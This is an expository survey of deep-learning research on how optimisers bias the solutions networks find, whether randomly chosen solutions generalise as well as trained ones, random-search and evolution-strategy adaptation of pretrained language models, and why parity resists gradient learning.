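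The choice of optimiser can change predictions even in a classifier with two weights. Suppose the only training example has features (2, 1) and belongs to the positive class. From zero, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (2, 1), whereas Adam moves them in the direction (1, 1). For a new input with features (1, −1.5), the first direction gives a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the two classifiers assign the input to different classes.

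Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this difference. Gradient descent favours a wide margin relative to the norm of the weights, while Adam favours one relative to the largest single weight. Their proof for Adam assumes that the step size shrinks over time and omits the small constant that Adam normally uses to avoid dividing by zero.

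Adam also loses much of the preference for low rank. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested whether nine optimisers could recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from fewer than 500 measurements of its 1,600 entries. All nine fitted the measurements. At their best step sizes, gradient descent, Muon and two others recovered the matrix with an average error below 0.3, while Adam's error was between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of step sizes.

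Singh's explanation is that Adam breaks a symmetry. Rotating both factors of the table in the same way leaves their product unchanged, and gradient descent reaches the same product from any rotated start. Adam doesn't, because it scales each weight separately. When Singh gradually replaced these separate scales with a single shared one, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.20. But preserving the symmetry is neither necessary nor sufficient for good recovery. One optimiser that breaks it did almost perfectly when its step size was reduced over a long enough schedule, and another that preserves it did worse than Adam.

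Losing a bias towards simple solutions can help when the simple pattern is the wrong one. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, using images with a corner patch whose colour matched the class. When they swapped the patch colours in the test images, accuracy was 86% for networks trained with Adam and 66.6% for those trained with SGD, which had relied more on the patch.

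Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that the result of such a test depends on how conspicuous the misleading pattern is. They added to each digit image a single pixel whose position revealed the answer, then tested the networks on images without it. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, because it learned the digit's shape first, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright and SGD learned the pixel first. Their analysis of simplified linear networks shows that Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weak ones first.

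Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding a structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues gave a linear network seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected by the same simple rule, and trained it on 14 of the 49 pairings. Both SGD and a simplified version of Muon fitted those 14 perfectly. Only the network trained with SGD applied the rule correctly to the other 35, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum needed to represent the rule.

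They found a similar difference in a small transformer trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but it did poorly on steps of −2 when trained with the full version of Muon.

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should design optimisers for the kind of solution they lead to, as well as for speed. In one example, small networks learned three versions of a digit task in sequence. Those trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights affect one another, forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or a variant of Adam.

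Most of these comparisons use small networks and artificial tasks. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train very large models with plain SGD, because training becomes unstable, so it is hard to test whether SGD's bias would help these models.

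## Would a random choice among the solutions do as well?

Gradient descent is more likely to find some solutions than others, but this bias may not be why trained networks work on new data. If nearly all solutions were good, it would hardly matter which one a search found. According to the volume hypothesis, this is close to the truth, because among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't.

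Guess and check tests the hypothesis directly by drawing random weights until a set fits the training data. This picks a solution at random, so the method's average test accuracy is the average over all solutions, weighted by volume. If gradient descent does no better, any search that reaches a low loss should work, unless it favours bad solutions. If gradient descent does much better, the abundance of solutions can't fully explain why trained networks generalise.

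Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* that bad solutions occupy comparatively small regions of weight space. Researchers have since disagreed about whether they do.

### Guessing until the network fits

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis under that name and reported that guess and check generalises about as well as SGD. They used LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s with more than 10,000 weights, and training sets of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10. They note that this network can fit all the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images.

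The training sets had to be tiny. Labeling 32 images by coin toss gets them all right about once in 4.3 billion (2³²) tries, and each extra image doubles that number. With ten classes, 30 images would take about 10³⁰ tries. A random network can beat these odds when the classes are easy to separate, but the number of tries needed still rises very quickly with the number of images.

Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with guess and check among networks with similar losses, rather than comparing the two methods' overall averages. Scaling up a classifier's weights can lower its loss without changing its decisions, so they normalised the weights in each layer before calculating the loss, then grouped the networks by loss. Within a group, guess and check did about as well as SGD. Test accuracy was higher in lower-loss groups and in wider networks.

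This grouping weakens the result. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD "would perform much much better" without the grouping, because guess and check mostly finds solutions with higher losses. The volume hypothesis is about all the solutions, so the comparison without groups is more relevant.

Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets, using searches that need no gradients. One of these, pattern search, changes a single weight at a time. Test accuracy was again similar to that of SGD, but they point out that these runs don't directly support the volume hypothesis, because such a search follows its own path through weight space and needn't pick solutions in proportion to their volume.

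### A handicap for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights in Chiang and colleagues' earlier experiments had put SGD at a disadvantage. Each weight was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a range large enough to make this network's outputs large. Once SGD classifies every training image correctly, large outputs make the loss tiny and the gradient almost zero, so training practically stops even if the boundary between the classes is still very close to some of the images.

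Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, which are smaller in layers with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check didn't change, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't affect which class it predicts.

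They then took networks from guess and check, which already fitted all 16 images, and trained them further with SGD. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, to about the level that SGD reaches from an ordinary start. SGD could therefore reach good solutions easily, even though they took up only a small part of the volume.

Whether guess and check improves with width also depends on how one normalises the loss. Chiang and colleagues divide a network's output by the product of its layers' norms. Peleg and Hein argue that this makes networks of different widths hard to compare, and divide instead by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image. Among networks with equal normalised losses, wider ones did better under Chiang and colleagues' method but worse under Peleg and Hein's.

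Average test accuracy avoids the problem because it needs no normalisation. Guess and check's average accuracy hardly changed with width in LeNet, a fully connected network or a small ResNet, while SGD's improved in all three. Extra layers made guess and check worse, and made SGD either worse or no better. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and that the harm from depth comes from the architecture. They don't claim depth is harmful in general, since deep networks often do very well with more data.

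### A proof for matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check can be much worse than gradient descent. The model is matrix factorisation with two or more factors, and its width is the number of hidden units between factors.

The table with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?) shows why width matters. With one hidden unit, the second row must be a multiple of the first, so every solution fills the gap with 4. With k hidden units, each entry is a sum of k random products, and when k is very large, the four entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Guess and check keeps only the draws that match the three known entries, but because the fourth is independent of them, it is as random as it would be without any training data.

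Alexander and colleagues prove this for any fixed depth and for activations such as tanh, whose output changes sign when the input does. As the width k grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution, the difference between the two methods shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. For the two-layer linear case with suitable measurements, earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the table at any width. In that case, gradient descent is necessary for good generalisation.

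Depth has the opposite effect in this model. Each random layer stretches some directions more than others, and the differences multiply. If every layer stretched one direction twice as much as another, ten layers would stretch it 1,024 times as much. The product of many random tables is therefore close to rank 1, and the probability that guess and check recovers the right table approaches 1 as layers are added. But the theorem assumes that the right table has rank 1, which is the kind of table that depth favors.

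Experiments with 5 × 5 tables and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Alexander and colleagues couldn't include ReLU because its many zeros meant guess and check needed too many draws. The width theorem assumes a fixed threshold for how closely a draw must fit the data, so a stricter threshold might still make guess and check work at a given width.

The theorem is compatible with the guarantees for random solutions. Madhow and Wang's limit on the error grows in proportion to the network's width, so with a fixed number of examples it guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough.

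### Evidence from molecular simulation

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, estimated the volume of the solutions without having to hit one by chance. They borrowed algorithms that physicists use to simulate molecules and calculated the entropy of a network's states, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy. At a low training loss, the accuracy with the highest entropy is the one that a random solution is most likely to have.

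Across four tasks, the high-entropy networks generally did better than those trained with SGD or similar methods, which supports the volume hypothesis much more strongly than a tie would. But the journal version (2026) adds that the advantage is larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one example it disappears once the network is wide enough. Peleg and Hein's experiments and the matrix factorisation theorem also suggest that random solutions compare less well with gradient descent as networks get wider.

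Typical solutions can differ from trained ones even when both have excellent test accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares high-entropy networks on modular arithmetic with networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights. After both kinds had learned the task, the researchers made them memorise new, noisy data. The high-entropy networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks dropped to about 75%. The choice of search therefore affected how robust the solution was on this task, although the difference was not visible in the original test accuracy.

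### Counting networks by their accuracy

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues had many more. To examine the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1, so the number of possible networks is finite and "volume" is just a count of networks.

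Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ versions of it, a number with 22,866 digits. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001, estimates how these versions are distributed without listing them. It divides them into cells, each with a particular training accuracy and a narrow range of test accuracy, and starts with the same estimated count for every cell. It then takes a random walk through the networks:

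1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and measure the new network's training and test accuracy.
2. Divide the estimated count of the current cell by that of the new network's cell. Move to the new network with this probability, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put.
3. Multiply the estimated count of the cell the walk is now in by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
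4. When the walk has visited all the cells about equally often, replace f with its square root and start counting visits again. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Suppose 1,000 times as many networks have 75% test accuracy as have 80%. Random flips then lead from 80% to 75% far more often than from 75% to 80%. If the estimated counts are correct, the walk accepts every move from 75% to 80% but only one in 1,000 moves from 80% to 75%, so it spends equal time in both cells. If the estimates are wrong, the walk visits some cells too often, and step 3 raises the estimates for those cells until the visits even out.

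Pakman and colleagues tested three networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with pictures of clothing. The base model has a layer of six image filters followed by 64 hidden units. The deeper model adds another layer of filters and has 76,282 weights in total. The wider model has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. They also trained the same binary networks with a gradient method that uses Adam, either on the full training set at each step (GD) or on small batches (SGD). The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Random" is the most common accuracy among the networks that fit all the training images.

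| Training images | Model | MNIST: random | GD | SGD | Fashion-MNIST: random | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
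| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient training did better than random choice in every case. For the base model on MNIST, full-batch training's lead fell from 30.2 points with 30 training images to 16.6 with 300 and 13.5 with 600. The solutions' test accuracies also became less spread out as the training set grew.

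The gap must eventually close as the training set grows, because all solutions would be perfect if the set contained every possible input. How fast it closes matters more, and the results on that are less clear. Most of the narrowing happened between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, the lead of full-batch training grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper model on MNIST. The lead of SGD grew slightly in three of the six comparisons, though by much less than the variation between training runs.

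The gap in percentage points can also shrink because both accuracies are approaching 100%. On MNIST with 30 images, the base model's random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training. With 600 images they made 2.2 times as many, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the convergence there is more convincing.

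Pakman and colleagues argue that the earlier studies disagree because they used different amounts of data. That probably explains part of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of it. Yang and colleagues found that random solutions generally did better than SGD, while in Pakman and colleagues' largest experiments, with 600 images, random solutions were still 6.7 to 11.7 points behind. A gap that shrinks with more data doesn't by itself explain why random solutions would do better than SGD. Other differences may also matter, such as network size, the use of binary weights or the quality of the gradient training.

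### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose also measure volume, but only around a single trained network. They estimate how much of the surrounding weight space gives networks that behave almost the same way. Guess and check depends instead on the total volume of all solutions, wherever they are.

Good solutions can sit in larger regions of weight space than bad ones and still take up less volume in total. Suppose a good solution's region takes up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of weight space, and each bad solution's region is 100,000 times smaller. If there are 10 billion bad regions for each good one, the bad regions together have 100,000 times the volume, and a random solution is almost certainly bad. Fan and colleagues point out that the volume hypothesis doesn't require each good solution to have a large region, because there may be many good solutions.

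Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume by moving away from the trained weights in random directions until the behaviour changes too much. In a million dimensions, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³²¹) times as much volume. A small sample of directions almost always misses the longest ones, so a simple average is far too low. They reduce this error by favouring directions in which the loss is likely to change slowly.

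They found that networks that generalise badly tend to have smaller regions, which fits the volume hypothesis. But this compares particular networks, so it doesn't show whether those that generalise well or those that generalise badly have the larger total volume.

### How much is due to the architecture, the optimiser and the data?

The base model's results on MNIST show roughly how much accuracy comes from the architecture and data and how much from gradient training. Guessing among the ten digits gives 10% test accuracy, and so does choosing uniformly at random among all functions that fit the training images. Choosing at random among the weight settings that fit 600 training images gives 75.0%. The architecture's bias and the data together account for this 65-point gain, and gradient training adds another 13.5 points. With only 30 training images, the architecture and data contribute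 18.5 points and gradient training contributes 30.2.

These figures are inconsistent with the strong version of the "many solutions" explanation, in which any search that reaches a low loss is good enough. They are also inconsistent with the view that gradient descent has to find rare good solutions among many useless ones, at least with a few hundred examples. The effects of the architecture and the data can't be separated any further, because the architecture's bias helps only if it suits the data.

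The division could be very different for a practical network. The wider model with 600 MNIST images needed about 970 million steps for each random walk and 645 hours of computing. At every step, the algorithm had to run the network on all the training images and 10,000 test images. The full MNIST training set is 100 times as large, and Pakman and colleagues found that both more data and more weights made the method slower. Guess and check is limited to even smaller problems.

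Larger experiments would also have to deal with models that never fit their training data exactly, including many language models. For these, they would need to test whether typical weight settings with the same training loss do as well as the trained model. Yang and colleagues' method can in principle make this comparison, because it estimates volume at each level of loss, but so far they have applied it only to small tasks. Nobody yet knows whether the remaining gap disappears with millions of examples or whether gradient descent keeps an advantage.

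## Does the search become easier after pretraining?

Nobody could find a practical language model by drawing all its weights at random, but random search works surprisingly well for adapting a pretrained model, as Gan and Isola found in *Neural Thickets* (2026). Developers usually start from such a model, whose weights are already good because pretraining ran gradient descent on a vast amount of text. A shorter post-training stage then fits the model to particular tasks or behavior.

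### How many nearby weight settings are better?

Gan and Isola nudge a pretrained model by adding a small random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to every weight. They define solution density as the probability that such a nudge raises the model's score on a task by at least a margin m:

density(m) = P[score(weights + nudge) ≥ score(weights) + m]

They measured the share of nudges that matched or beat the original model's score, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights and nudges with a standard deviation of 0.005. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, almost none of the nudges to the smallest model did so, compared with 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest.

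These figures use a margin of zero, so they also count nudges that make no real difference. Part of the rise may be because larger models tolerate noise of this size better. But density also rose with model size when Gan and Isola required a gain of 5%.

Most of the improved models got better at some tasks but not others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 nudged versions of each model on seven tasks and calculated one minus the average correlation between the rankings. The result is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are uncorrelated. It rose steadily with model size.

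Pretraining can end near specialists, which are weights that do better on one task and worse on others. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. The average loss is w² + 1, so training on both tasks ends at w = 0. From there, a small increase in w helps A and harms B, and a small decrease does the opposite.

If a task's score still has a slope at the current weights, about half of all small random changes to the weights improve it, however many weights there are. The same holds for the small mutations that Whitelam and colleagues analysed. The effects of these changes follow a bell curve, so the best of 5,000 is about 3.7 standard deviations above the average. An untrained language model gets practically every problem wrong, and so do models with slightly different weights, so there is no slope to exploit.

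### Three regimes in a small model

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve from the values before it. They tried 1,000 nudges and tested whether the network would continue a straight line. Without pretraining, the nudges hardly changed the predictions, and none made the network continue the line. After pretraining on a mixture of sine waves, lines, square waves and other shapes, different nudges gave different continuations, and some followed the line closely. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, so there was little for the nudges to improve.

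They call these regimes the needle in a haystack, the thicket and the plateau. Language models also need pretraining for the method to work. When the search started from untrained weights, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. The search also failed to improve a small version of GPT-2.

In Wolfram's comparison, pretraining moves the builder to a place with more useful stones. Almost none of the stones near a random starting point are useful, but many near a large pretrained model are, and picking up a few at random may be enough. But gradient descent brought the builder there, so the success of random search after pretraining is not evidence that random search could have replaced gradient descent from the start.

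### Letting the best fifty vote

Gan and Isola turned the finding into a method called RandOpt. It draws 5,000 nudges, scores each nudged model on 200 training examples and keeps the best 50. All 50 models then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. No nudge depends on the result of another, so a large enough cluster can test them all at once.

They compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, and with evolution strategies (ES), which also use random nudges but move a single model in many steps. All the methods used about the same amount of training computation. The table gives accuracy in per cent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion weights.

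| Task | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt | ES with 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 35.4 | 44.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
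| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| USPTO (classifying reactions) | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 46.3 |

RandOpt gives 50 answers to each question, while PPO, GRPO and plain ES give one. In another comparison on Countdown, voting brought all three to about 79%. The computation needed for voting can be reduced by training a single model on the 50 models' answers. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, RandOpt raised GSM8K accuracy from 58.8% to 76.4%, and the single model reached 74.9%.

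Some of the gain is superficial, because a strict checker marks a correct number wrong if the model doesn't put it after the expected symbols. Gan and Isola found that 19.0 percentage points of a 3-billion-weight model's gain on GSM8K came from fixing the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 came from problems the model had previously got wrong. Formatting also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gain.

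### Do the weights have to change?

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains without changing any weights. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of one), it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. To make each version of the model, Dufour and colleagues added a random number to each token's score and kept those numbers the same for all questions, which gave that version slight preferences for certain tokens. They then selected the best 50 versions and let them vote, as in RandOpt. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Changing the scores was better in three and worse in three.

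They also tested voting alone, with 50 randomly sampled answers from the original model. These are the results on Countdown:

| Model | Before | Nudged weights | Nudged token scores | Voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

For the two larger models, voting accounts for the whole gain on this task. Gan and Isola had measured only 66.8% for voting with the OLMo model, which made RandOpt look much better by comparison. Selection does matter for the smallest model, probably because its unfiltered answers are too unreliable.

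The individual "experts" also did worse on new examples than their selection scores suggested. The best nudged version of the OLMo model gained 11 points on the Countdown examples used to select it, but only 2.4 on new ones. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure in the surrounding weights, and their language experiments only cover models with up to 7 billion weights. But RandOpt's high scores are weak evidence for such structure, since the same procedure works without changing the weights.

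Lucky scores are still a problem with a better search method. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) used all the earlier scores to choose each new nudge. With 200 trials, this usually found a single model at least as good as the best of 1,000 random ones. In one GSM8K run, though, the top candidates' scores on the selection examples rose from about 80% to 88% while their test accuracy stayed at about 68%.

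Cendra and colleagues also found signs that some good solutions near a pretrained model are rare. One of their ten runs on Countdown with a 3-billion-weight model reached 34% test accuracy, compared with an average of about 20%. Random search never found a model this good, and their later runs didn't find that region again.

### One constant vector per layer

Other evidence suggests that pretraining supplies most of what a task needs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, froze all of a model's weights and trained only one vector per layer, which they added to the layer's output. Each vector is the same for every input, so any difference between the model's answers to two questions must come from the frozen weights.

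The constant vectors were, on average, about as accurate as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable update to each weight matrix. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy was 62.0% before adaptation, 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the constant vectors. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the vectors contained about 40,000 numbers, while LoRA trained 9.2 million.

In a copy of OLMo-2-7B saved after 9 billion tokens of pretraining, constant vectors already raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions, adapted copies did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining reached about 105 billion tokens.

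Constant vectors can't add an ability that the model lacks. Gröger and colleagues trained four models to sort lists of made-up words into three groups by various rules. The vectors worked perfectly when the rule depended on the first letter, but were close to chance (33%) when it depended on the number of vowels. A large LoRA reached 52% and 55% accuracy on the vowel rule in two of the models. Across all the rules and models, the vectors succeeded only where a linear formula could recover the answer from the original model's internal activity.

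Gröger and colleagues use these vectors to explain Gan and Isola's experts. Each behaviour has a region of vectors that produce it, and a random nudge gives an expert if its effect lands in that region. They measured the width of a region by rotating and rescaling the trained vectors until the behaviour weakened. Then they repeated the random search with 300 nudges at each of several sizes, kept the best 20, and counted a model as an expert if it gained at least 10 points on new examples.

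On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, but in ten of the 18, at most 3% of the shortlisted versions qualified. The share was highest, at 87%, for Qwen2.5-3B and one other model. Gan and Isola traced most of Qwen2.5-3B's gain to formatting, so some of its experts may only have learned to format their answers.

Experts were much rarer for nine other behaviours, such as copying the input or answering in French, and the search found them in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour. Consistent with the explanation, they appeared in none of the quarter of combinations with the narrowest regions and in 17% of the quarter with the widest. The search found no expert at answering in French in any model, although a trained vector could push models towards doing so. A pretrained model can therefore have an ability that random search is very unlikely to bring out.

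### Evolution strategies at scale

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adapted all the weights of models with billions of them without calculating gradients. At each step they tested 30 nudges and moved the weights towards those that scored above average and away from those that scored below:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardised score × nudge)

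Here α sets the step size. On average, the update points up the slope of a smoothed version of the score. Earlier versions of the method used 10,000 or more nudges per step for networks with only millions of weights. On Countdown, the method raised a 3-billion-weight model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while PPO reached 20.1% and GRPO reached 32.5%. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that larger models need fewer nudges per step, which fits the rise in solution density.

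Solutions with similar accuracy can have very different weights. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on Countdown and reached 75.1% accuracy with ES and 74.5% with GRPO. ES moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Yet accuracy did not drop significantly along the straight line between the two solutions.

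Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Averaging N nudges leaves some random movement in every weight, and over T steps that movement adds up to a distance of about α√(dT/N) for d weights. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 nudges, the formula gives 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. Nearly all the movement was therefore drift in directions that hardly affect the task.

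Such drift can still affect other abilities. After training on four tasks in a row, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points with ES and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) presents forgetting as a general weakness of ES, but Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets. In their experiments, models largely kept their other abilities with suitable training settings.

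### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select them?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

Much of the debate concerns pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that RL-trained models do better than their base models when k is small, but that the base models overtake them when k reaches the tens or hundreds.

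Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the easy one.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve without extending it. One reason is that a model has no success to learn from when all its attempts at a problem fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this limit. The loss of range may also depend on the training method. In Ba and colleagues' experiments after training on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the base model at both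 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons, while ES improved the average at 1, 16 and 32 attempts.

Pass@k can overstate how well the base model reasons, because wrong reasoning sometimes produces the right answer, and more attempts give more chances for this to happen. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) also required the reasoning to be correct, and found that training helped at every k by this measure.

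*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by making the parts of a task more reliable. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 50% of the time, it completes all ten in about 0.1% of attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes all ten in about 60% of attempts. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, because a language model gives every possible text, including any correct solution, a probability above zero.

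*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It attributes the gain on hard competition problems to a few decisions that the base model would not make. It also discusses an earlier finding that starting Qwen3's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability before reinforcement learning.

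## When does training fail to find a solution?

Sometimes gradient descent makes no progress at all, even though the network is large enough and a solution exists. The slogan "many solutions" runs together three conditions that can hold or fail separately:

- **Existence:** some setting of the weights solves the task.
- **Abundance:** solutions take up enough of weight space for a random draw to hit one.
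- **Guidance:** the gradient leads from the starting weights towards a solution.

Training fails for the single unit that can't compute "exactly one input is 1" because no solution exists. Guess and check works only when solutions are common. Gradient descent can find rare solutions if it has guidance toward them, which is how it trains networks that nobody could find by guessing. Parity is the standard example of a task that has solutions but provides almost no guidance.

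### Almost right is no better than wrong

A parity function outputs whether the number of ones at a secret set of input positions is odd. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the output for 10110 is "odd", because all three positions hold a one. The learner gets random inputs with their outputs and has to predict the outputs for new inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to learn parity functions. For n input positions, about 3n/2 hidden units are enough to compute any parity, and they used 10n. Training still became harder as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

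A partly correct guess scores no better than any other wrong guess. Suppose the learner has found positions 1 and 3 but missed position 4. Its answer is right whenever position 4 holds a zero and wrong whenever it holds a one, so it scores exactly 50%, as does every other wrong set of positions.

### How much does the gradient depend on the target?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a limit on this dependence. When the answers are written as +1 and −1 and the squared loss is averaged over all inputs, the gradient for each weight has two parts: one that doesn't involve the answers, and the average of answer × slope. The slope is the rate at which the output changes with that weight.

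Any two parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the 2ⁿ parities behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these averages, added up over all 2ⁿ possible targets, can't exceed the mean squared slope. Adding up over the weights as well gives

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / 2ⁿ

where G² is the mean squared length of the output's gradient. The limit applies at every point in weight space and to every architecture.

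At n = 30, 2⁻³⁰ is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and its square root is about 0.00003. The gradient for one secret set therefore typically differs from the average over all sets by at most 0.00003 G. A batch of B examples has a sampling error of about G/√B, so detecting the difference would take a batch of about a billion examples, roughly the number of possible 30-bit inputs. At n = 100, the difference is below 10⁻¹⁵ G, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

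The gradient here may be large, but it is nearly the same whichever positions are secret. This problem is different from bad local minima, which trap some small networks.

The bound covers only a secret set chosen at random. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable network can learn the parity of all the bits, a target known in advance. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon add that the bound doesn't prove SGD must fail, since the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual examples.

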